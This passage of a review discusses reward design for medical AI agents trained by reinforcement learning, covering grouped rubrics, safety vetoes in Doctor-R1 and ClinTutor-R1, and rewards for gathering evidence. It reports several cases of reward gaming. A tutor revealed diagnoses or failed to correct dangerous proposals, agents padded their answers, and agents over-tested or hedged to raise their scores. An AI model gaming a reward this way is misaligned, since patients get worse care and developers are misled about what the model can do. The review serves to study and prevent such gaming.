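R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

K is the number of groups, and W is the total weight of the criteria in a group. S is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group, including any that forbid something, and 0 otherwise.

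Grouping changes how much a single criterion is worth. In Wendi's case, telling her to stop the drug is one of three grouped criteria. If the agent becomes 10 percentage points more likely to do so, a weighted sum adds 0.01 to the expected reward, however often the agent meets the other two. Grouping adds about 0.024 if the agent already meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only about 0.001 if it meets each of them 20% of the time. An agent therefore gains much more from completing a group it has nearly mastered than from earning an isolated easy point.

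The same arithmetic gives the agent little reason to start learning the emergency group if that group is the hardest, and the agent can earn more from the others. The group scores are still added together, so an agent can make up for failing one group by completing another.

Each group also has a failure clause, which describes an error, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

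The clauses matter most for faults that no criterion mentions. In the paper's editing experiment, adding a needless high-risk test barely changed the weighted-sum reward. It lowered the reward by 1.4 points when the original criteria were only grouped, and by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Naming an item without discussing it still raised the reward by 2.2 points under ProRubric, compared with 7.3 points under the weighted sum.

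After training with ProRubric, the four-billion-parameter model's appropriateness was 36.8, almost 11 points higher than with the weighted sum but still well below the untrained model's:

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
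| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric is clearly better than adding up separate criterion scores, but the table doesn't show that all-or-nothing groups are the reason. Partial credit worked about as well, as did asking the judge for one overall mark on the original checklist, which gave 36.7. None of the successful versions scores every criterion separately and adds up the results. The failure clauses may have helped, but the 2.3-point difference is within the variation between training runs. The grouping may matter more on science questions, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of lost appropriateness and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

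ProRubric also seems to slow the decline more than prevent it. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under the weighted sum, while under ProRubric it was still 50.3. By the end of training, it had fallen to 35.3 under ProRubric as well. ProRubric's answers had also grown to about 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's average, because extra text can still help complete another group. Stopping early would have kept most of the appropriateness, though perhaps with less coverage.

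In the paper's medical experiments, appropriateness rose to its highest level, 66.3, when the same model learned to imitate the sample answers supplied with RubricHub instead of training on a rubric reward. Its score on HealthBench's own criteria was about as high as ProRubric's, at 35.1 against 34.7, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. For a developer who has good examples, imitating them may be a safer starting point than any way of adding up criteria.

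### Vetoes in Doctor-R1 and ClinTutor-R1

A veto works like a gate, except that it usually replaces the score with a penalty below zero. In Doctor-R1, a judge marks every turn of the consultation on eight qualities, each from −5 to +5. A negative mark for safety sets the turn's reward to −1, and a negative mark for reasoning or medical accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of the eight marks, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The lowest possible reward without a veto is about −0.52, so an unsafe turn always scores lower than a safe but poor one.

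The veto applies to each turn separately, so good turns can offset an unsafe one. If rewards are summed over the conversation, nine good turns at 0.5 and one unsafe turn total 3.5, more than the 3.0 from ten safe but mediocre turns at 0.3. HealthCraft's gate prevents this by applying to the whole episode.

Lai and colleagues tested the veto by training another version of the agent with the weighted average alone. The share of responses with a negative safety mark was 0.80% with the veto and 1.80% without it. The rate more than doubled, as they report, but on a test set of 500 cases that is nine responses instead of four, a difference chance could easily produce. The score for handling emergency referrals was also lower without the veto, at 52.72 compared with 54.44.

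Lai and colleagues counted unsafe responses with their own evaluator, so the result partly reflects how well the agent learned to satisfy that evaluator. Its ranking of four models had a correlation of only about 0.24 with the ranking by human experts. The experiment isolates the veto, but it is weak evidence that the veto made the agent safer.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a tutor to guide a group of simulated medical students through a case by asking questions that help them work out the diagnosis. In early experiments, the tutor learned two shortcuts. When the reward emphasized whether the students reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor told them the answer. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes failed to correct a student who proposed something dangerous.

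The two shortcuts needed different remedies. Criteria about teaching addressed the first, because a tutor that gives away the answer misses the points awarded for asking good questions. A veto addressed the second by setting the whole reward to −15 if an answer is factually wrong, unsafe or badly structured, however pleasant its tone. A safety veto would not have stopped the tutor from revealing a correct diagnosis, which is neither false nor unsafe.

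During training, the share of answers that triggered the veto fell from 8–12% to below 2%. He and colleagues conclude that the tutor learned the safety limits. That is plausible, but the veto also covers badly structured answers, and a model can learn structure quickly without becoming safer. Separate counts for the two kinds of failure would have shown whether unsafe answers became less common.

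The comparison between trained versions is more convincing. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded each version from 1 to 10 on two sets of cases:

| Version | Safety and professionalism, first set | Safety and professionalism, second set | Teaching, first set | Teaching, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.65 | 7.40 | 7.58 | 7.40 |
| Trained without the veto | 6.92 | 7.15 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
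| Trained with the veto | 8.26 | 8.53 | 8.33 | 8.41 |

Without the veto, reinforcement learning improved the teaching but made the tutor less safe than before training. A weighted sum allows this because gains in teaching can offset losses in safety. With the veto, training also improved safety, and the teaching scores were almost the same as without it. The difference in safety is about four times the variation between runs, but it still depends on a language model's grades, since the human experts assessed only the finished tutor.

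It is unclear why a version trained without any points for clinical accuracy and safety scored 7.55 and 7.84 for safety, higher than the version that kept those points but had no veto. The version without the points may have kept the veto, which would suggest that most of the safety improvement comes from the veto. The paper doesn't describe that version in enough detail to tell.

### How large a penalty, and for what

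Under GRPO, a penalty of −15 discourages an unsafe rollout only slightly more than a gate that sets its score to 0. For example, if seven of eight rollouts are safe and score between 5 and 7, with an average of 6, the unsafe one gets an advantage of about −2.4 with a score of 0 and about −2.6 with a score of −15. The larger penalty mainly affects the safe rollouts. It inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst of them from about 0.9 to 0.3. A very large penalty can therefore make the agent slower to learn which safe answers are better.

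The trigger for the penalty also matters. In OpenEnv's *DIPG Safety Environment (DIPGSafetyEnv)*, a model answers questions about a fatal childhood brain tumor using only the text it receives. An answer in the wrong format gets a penalty such as −10, regardless of its content. An answer in the right format gets a reward such as +10 before its content is scored. The developers added this rule because models were struggling to learn the format and the reasoning at the same time. This is a sensible first stage of training, but the gate checks only format. A correct answer with a misplaced marker gets −10, and if the rewards for content are much smaller than 10, a model could score well with correctly formatted answers that are wrong.

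Graded penalties avoid some of the problems of an all-or-nothing rule. Liévin and colleagues' reward, for example, deducts 2 points for invented clinical information but only half a point for a missing termination signal. A rollout with one minor fault can therefore score higher than one with several serious faults, so the scores usually differ enough for the agent to learn from even when every rollout is flawed.

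Some safety failures are omissions, such as never asking about suicidal thoughts. A filter that scans an agent's messages for dangerous advice can't catch these, because the messages may contain nothing unsafe. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* tested an agent on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behavior. After training against a clinical rubric, the agent underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the original model. It missed warning signs in 6.2%, down from 10.9%. But the trained agent still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated intakes.

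## Rewarding evidence without rewarding needless tests

A developer can reward an agent for asking a critical question instead of penalizing it for leaving one out. The agent may then collect evidence just to earn the reward. Extra tests that raise the score without helping the patient are as much a shortcut as guessing, and in a hospital they cause delay, expense and sometimes injury. A reward for evidence therefore has to depend on whether the question matters.

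### Paying for reduced uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz pay for each answer according to how much it reduces uncertainty about the patient's true condition. They measure uncertainty as entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one possible condition, given the findings so far. Entropy is zero when the condition is certain and highest when all the conditions are equally likely. The unit is the nat. If ΔH is the fall in entropy after an answer, the training reward is

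R = U[state][action] − c × questions + λ × (sum of ΔH over all answers).

The first two terms are the outcome-only reward from the same experiments, and λ sets the reward per nat of information. The information credit applies only in training. Every agent is tested with the outcome-only reward, so an agent can't raise its test score just by collecting credit.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have an emergency or not, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. A positive finding raises the probability of an emergency to 90%, and entropy falls to 0.33. With λ = 0.1, this reduction of 0.37 nats adds 0.037 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. Repeating the question doesn't change the probabilities, so the agent only receives the 0.03 penalty.

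The credit for a question at least offsets its penalty when λ × ΔH ≥ c. A useful question in the anticoagulant task reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, so with λ = 0.1 the credit is about 0.033 and the penalty is 0.03. The two roughly cancel, whether or not the answer changes the decision.

Over a whole episode, the credits add up to the starting entropy minus the entropy left when the agent commits, so the starting entropy caps what an agent can earn by asking questions. Murphy and Saenz add this total to the single reward for the episode, so GRPO still doesn't give more credit to the question that made the difference.

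### Finding the right amount of credit

Murphy and Saenz trained the anticoagulant agent with four values of λ. The oracle averages about 2.8 questions per case in this task. The last column of the table adds back the 0.03 deducted for each question, so it reflects only the value of the final decisions.

| Training | Questions per case | Attempts with one question | Average reward | Decisions alone |
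|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.061 |
| λ = 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.027 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.044 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.032 |

With λ = 0.03, a useful question earns only 0.01, and the agent asked even fewer questions than with no credit. The way GRPO normalizes rewards probably explains why such a small credit did so little. When two rollouts end in the same decision, the one with an extra useful question scores 0.02 lower instead of 0.03 lower, and dividing by the standard deviation removes most of that difference. GRPO favors the extra question only when the credit exceeds the cost, and the question count more than doubled between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.1.

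At λ = 0.1, which Murphy and Saenz call the best-calibrated setting, the agent averaged 2.67 questions, close to the oracle's average, but 62% of attempts still stopped after one question. If every attempt asked at least one, the others averaged about 5.4, in a task with only six findings. At λ = 0.2, the attempts that went past one question averaged 5.5. More credit seems to have changed how often the agent went past one question, without teaching it when to stop.

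The setting that matched the oracle's average didn't improve the overall reward either. Compared with outcome-only training, it led to 1.27 more questions per case, which lowered the reward by 0.038 and improved the decisions by only 0.014. The oracle's small lead over the best fixed action in this task is surely part of the reason, but the untrained model's decisions were worth more than those of any trained version, so there was still some room to improve. At λ = 0.2, the agent asked nearly three more questions than with no credit and its decisions were almost exactly as good, so the credit was rewarding over-testing. Murphy and Saenz trained each version only once, so the small differences in reward may be chance, but the differences in question counts are large.

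### Better questions, but not many more

Information credit helped more in the diagnostic task. Over three training runs with λ = 0.2, the average reward was 0.313, compared with 0.285 for outcome-only training. The ranges of the two sets of runs overlap, so this gain alone would be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for the 35 moderate-risk patients, where the share with at least one of twelve attempts close to the oracle's reward rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

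The agent asked only slightly more questions, 2.1 per case against 1.8, while the oracle asked 3.9. So the agent seems to have learned to choose its questions better.

Setting λ = 0.2 led to too many questions in the anticoagulant task but too few in the diagnostic task, which may be because the maximum credit differs between them. The diagnostic task has three levels of risk, so the starting entropy can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the total credit can't exceed 0.22. The anticoagulant task has nine combinations of clotting and bleeding risk, which doubles both limits. A developer would have to tune λ again for each task, and a real clinic has no oracle whose question count could serve as a target.

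For the two high-risk patients, the average reward rose from 0.098 to 0.157, about the same as the untrained model's 0.160. The agent asked these patients an average of 1.1 to 1.5 questions, and admitting an emergency patient earns 0.20 before the deduction for questions. An agent that asked 1.3 questions and hedged by always admitting the patient would score 0.16, so on average this agent did no better than hedging.

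Information credit also failed to preserve the careful habits that the refill agent had learned from worked examples. The agent's questions fell from 2.8 to 1.6 per case, and its high-risk value fell from 0.195 to 0.043, barely above the 0.032 seen after outcome-only training. The high-risk value was still 0.205 at an early checkpoint, so the credit delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

### Training the questions and the decision separately

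With information credit, asking questions and committing to an action still compete within one reward. Murphy and Saenz therefore tried decoupled training, in which the same model works in two modes. In the exploring mode, it can ask but not commit, and it earns reward for findings that make it possible to identify the patient's condition. In the deciding mode, it sees only those findings, and its reward is the utility of the action it chooses. Each mode has its own updates, so a rollout can't score better by skipping questions and committing early. In testing, the agent explores and then decides.

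| Diagnostic agent | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Decoupled, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Decoupled, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

At step 40, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the oracle's reward on both emergencies, which no other method achieved. But this result comes from a single run, and Murphy and Saenz chose the checkpoint by its results on the test cases. Twenty steps later, the advantage had disappeared and the number of questions was still rising.

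For patients with nothing seriously wrong, the share of cases with at least one attempt close to the oracle's reward dropped from 0.48 to 0.04. This drop can overstate the loss in reward, because "close" means within 0.03, the penalty for one question. An agent that makes the right decision after two unnecessary questions misses that threshold while losing only 0.06. The step-40 agent still had the highest overall value in the table, so its better decisions more than offset the penalties for its extra questions.

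Whether that is a good trade depends on what the extra questions are. In a hospital, two unnecessary CT scans do more harm than two unnecessary questions, because they expose the patient to radiation and can turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. This simulator deducts 0.03 for every finding requested, whether the agent asks about breathlessness or orders a troponin test, so the penalty can't teach the agent that difference.

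### A gap that training did not repair

Murphy and Saenz also asked whether evidence rewards could repair a model trained on too few emergencies. They trained diagnostic models on worked examples, removing some or all of the high-risk ones. When they removed all of them, the model chose emergency treatment in none of the sampled attempts, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce. When they kept 30% of them, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts, so a repair was possible in principle.

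They tried to repair this second model and tested it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk:

| Model | Overall value | High-risk value | Low-risk cases with an attempt close to the oracle | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few emergency examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 92% | 3.0 |
| Then information credit | 0.236 | 0.092 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Then decoupled training | 0.292 | 0.040 | 16% | 4.3 |

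Both methods made disastrous decisions in emergencies less common but lowered the overall value. Neither taught the model to handle emergencies properly. The agent trained with information credit asked high-risk patients 1.4 questions on average. If it had admitted all of them after that many questions, it would have scored about 0.16 instead of 0.092.

This is probably because admitting the patient is much easier to learn than the full sequence of four findings and emergency treatment, and already scores better than the model's usual mistake. The experiment had no outcome-only version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the evidence rewards helped. A developer who finds such a gap would probably do better to add the missing examples than to adjust λ.

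### Paying for reports the agent has opened

Nobody can calculate entropy exactly for a published case of a rare disease. Zhan and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of the available specialist reports that the agent has obtained. Their reward for a diagnosis is

R = correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √coverage).

With four reports available, a correct diagnosis earns 0.10 if the agent has opened none, 0.55 with one, 0.74 with two, 0.88 with three and 1.00 with all four. Because of the square root, the first report adds the most to the score. Viewing an image without getting its report doesn't count, and repeated requests add nothing.

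Multiplying the evidence score by correctness means that an agent that opens every report but names the wrong disease gets nothing. *Digital Hospital*, a training environment built on OpenEnv, lacks this protection. To discourage guessing, it gives 0.15 to 0.25 for a thorough workup with the wrong diagnosis and only 0.10 for a correct guess without a workup. An agent that can't diagnose anything can therefore outscore one that guesses correctly, simply by ordering every test.

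The reward designed by Zhan and colleagues still encourages the agent to open needless reports. Suppose an agent has read one report out of four and has a 50% chance of being right. Opening the other three raises its expected reward from 0.275 to 0.50 even if they don't change its diagnosis. Nothing directly penalizes a test. The only constraint is a limit of twenty turns, and the trained agent used nearly all of them. Coverage in training also counts only records with images, so the agent gets no credit for ordering a blood test that settles the diagnosis, but does get credit for an X-ray report that adds nothing.

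An agent can also open a report without using it. When physicians reviewed trajectories with correct diagnoses, 28% did not earn a good mark for using evidence and revising the diagnosis. The formula gives those trajectories the same reward as equally thorough ones in which the report led the agent to change its diagnosis.

The agent obtained more of the findings after reinforcement learning, but the formula may not be the cause. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of removing several parts of their training method, but not the coverage term. The agent's budgets for questions and tests also grew during training, which could have raised coverage even without a reward for it.

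### Paying for the findings that matter

Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, weight each finding by its importance. Before training, a language model that knows the true diagnosis gives every fact in the patient's record a score from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). Their method, called SIFT, then adds up the scores of the facts the agent found and divides by the total for the case. In most of their runs, the reward was

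R = correct × (0.5 + share of importance found) − 0.05 × turns ÷ 7.

In one of their cases, a gallstone had passed through a hole into a man's bowel and blocked his stomach outlet. The twelve facts in his record are worth 16 points in total, with 12 for the CT findings, 4 for the endoscopy findings, and none for his liver tests or raised lipase. A correct diagnosis after the CT alone earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, less a small deduction for turns. Ordering the blood tests as well only increases the deduction, while ordering the endoscopy earns another 0.25.

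To test whether importance matters, Li and colleagues trained another agent to find as large a share of all the facts as possible, counting every fact equally. It gathered more evidence, but more of it was irrelevant. They then had the same strong model, GPT-5.1, make a diagnosis from each agent's findings, so any difference had to come from the evidence. The SIFT agents' findings led to more correct diagnoses.

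Li and colleagues also looked for what predicted a correct diagnosis across 324 results. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of findings that were hallmarks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Total coverage and the share of irrelevant findings had no statistically significant effect, although coverage came fairly close (p = 0.077). The researchers conclude that success depends on the quality of the findings rather than how many there are. This goes somewhat too far, because a case with several hallmark findings is also likely to be an easier case. The comparison between the two agents is better evidence for the same idea.

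SIFT raised accuracy by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for two models on two sets of cases. The test sets had 75 and 81 cases, so each gain is about three to five patients. There was no version trained on correctness alone, so some of the gain might have come from any reinforcement learning in the same simulator.

The trained Qwen3-32B was right on only 35% of pancreatitis cases, the worst of all the models tested, although it was the best on gallbladder inflammation at 74%. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward works poorly when no single finding is decisive, as in pancreatitis, which doctors diagnose from any two of three criteria. The grading may also explain the low score. If gallstones caused the pancreatitis, the grader rejects "acute pancreatitis" unless the answer mentions the gallstones, because they change the treatment. The agent may therefore have recognized the disease but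 left out its cause. There were only 26 pancreatitis cases, and the other trained model scored 63% on them.

Needless tests can mislead the agent in this simulator. When an agent orders a test that isn't in the record, the simulator often makes up a result. For a man who had swallowed mercury, the made-up blood levels ranged from normal to high enough to require immediate treatment. Such findings earn no reward because they match no fact on the list. A stricter simulator that refused all such tests gave the agents too little to learn from.

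### Paying for a match with the doctors' tests

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, compare the agent's tests with a reference list drawn from what doctors did for the real patient. Their agent, DiagAgent, receives

R = diagnosis + 0.5 × F1 + 0.1 for finishing within twelve turns,

where the diagnosis counts 1 if correct and 0 if not, and

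F1 = 2 × matching tests ÷ (tests ordered + tests on the reference list).

If the list has four tests, ordering exactly those gives an F1 of 1. Ordering all four plus six others gives 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57, and ordering only one of the four gives 0.40. Both over-testing and under-testing therefore lower the reward.

The experiment includes the comparison that the other two studies lack, between the same model trained with and without the payment for evidence. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter version on 750 cases:

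| Training | Turns | Share of tests ordered that were on the list | Share of the list ordered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 8.4 | 33% | 47% | 36% |
| Then diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 34% | 31% | 59% |
| Then both rewards | 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 61% |

Rewarding only the diagnosis greatly improved accuracy, but the agent ordered a third fewer of the reference tests. With the F1 reward, it ordered almost as many of them as before reinforcement learning, in about three fewer turns. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a reward can increase useful testing without simply increasing testing of every kind.

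Accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points with the F1 reward, and by 0.9 and 2.9 points in two other models. Each gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, though all three models improved. If the extra tests hardly changed the diagnoses, many may have been unnecessary for these patients, or the agent may not have used the results well.

The reference list is also a questionable standard. Qiu and colleagues had a language model remove routine tests from the list, but it still reflects what one patient's doctors chose to do. An agent loses reward for ordering a better test that those doctors didn't think of. In one printed case, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, the agent ordered the right tests and made the diagnosis but never called for resuscitation or alerted the surgeons, steps that a reward for evidence doesn't cover.

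The four designs differ most in what they pay for incomplete work:

| Reward | Correct guess, no evidence | Wrong diagnosis, full evidence | Correct diagnosis, full evidence | A needless test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | Raises the reward if it releases another report |
| Li and colleagues | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | Loses about 0.007 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | Lowers the F1 payment |
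| *Digital Hospital* | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.85 | No stated penalty |

The figures for Li and colleagues leave out the small deduction for turns. The reward used by Qiu and colleagues still gives a lucky guess more than two-thirds of the maximum, so it deters guessing only if guesses are usually wrong.

### How medical exams dealt with thoroughness

Medical exams had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they often used patient-management problems, written cases in which the candidate chose what to do for a patient. According to *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, a review of such methods, experts often disagreed about the right answers, and experienced clinicians did not always score higher than juniors. If the scoring favored thoroughness, that could explain the clinicians' scores, since experienced doctors often need fewer steps.

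Canada's licensing exam replaced these problems in 1992 with shorter cases that score only the key features, which are the critical steps or the ones candidates are most likely to get wrong. The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) describe the change as a shift away from testing thoroughness. If the key feature of a knee pain case is considering an infected joint, a candidate gets a point for that and none for listing other causes.

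In one sample case, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has painless bleeding. The candidate gets one point each for suspecting a low-lying placenta, ordering a pelvic ultrasound, not sending her home, and avoiding a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding. A candidate who chooses more than six of the sixteen listed actions loses every point except the one for the diagnosis.

That limit stops a candidate from ordering everything, but the scoring would be a poor reward for an agent. A blank answer sheet scores two points out of four because it avoids both forbidden actions, and a candidate who chooses the potentially fatal examination can still score three. Human candidates have other reasons not to exploit these flaws, and the exam has many other cases. For reinforcement learning, the scoring would need a safety gate for the examination and no points for inaction.

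### Paying for a better decision

Key features come closer than entropy to measuring what a clinic should reward, because they concern what the doctor ought to do. Entropy counts all uncertainty equally. Suppose one test distinguishes two equally likely viruses that need the same care, and another settles whether a patient with a 5% chance of an emergency has one. The virus test removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty and the emergency test only 0.20 on average, so information credit gives the virus test more than three times as much reward, even though its result can't change the treatment.

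The diagnostic task is partly protected from this because its hidden states are levels of risk rather than diseases. A simulator with thousands of diseases as hidden states would lack this protection.

Murphy and Saenz propose, as future work, rewarding the expected reduction in regret or the chance that an answer changes the best action. With their utilities, treating an emergency instead of admitting the patient gains 0.75. The emergency test is worth 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, slightly more than the 0.03 deducted for running it, while the virus test is worth nothing. The calculation should use the simulator's probabilities, not the agent's changes of mind. Otherwise the agent could start with a bad guess and earn reward for correcting it.

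The drawback is that one answer often isn't enough to change a decision. Suppose emergency treatment is the better choice only when the probability of an emergency is above 60%, and a first positive finding raises it from 20% to 40%. The best action is still admission, so the finding earns no reward, even though the agent can't reach 60% without it. Entropy credit would at least reward some of the first steps. In the diagnostic task, where emergency treatment needs several findings, a reward based on only the next question could leave the agent stuck with the same behavior it learned from outcome-only training.

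The oracle's calculation avoids this because it accounts for all the questions that could follow. A developer could reward the agent with the change in the oracle's expected reward after each answer. After the 0.03 deduction, the best available question would then average zero, and every other question would average below zero. Committing too early would also score below zero, by exactly the value of the questions the agent should have asked. GRPO would blur this signal by giving the whole episode one score, so the signal would suit a method that also compares individual steps, such as GiGPO.

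Murphy and Saenz could do this in the three tasks they designed, where the oracle already exists, but they haven't tried it. For real cases, somebody would have to estimate how likely each result is and how much each decision matters. Clinicians could make these estimates for a short list of key features per case. A language model could make them for thousands of cases, but the agent would then learn to exploit whatever that model overestimates.
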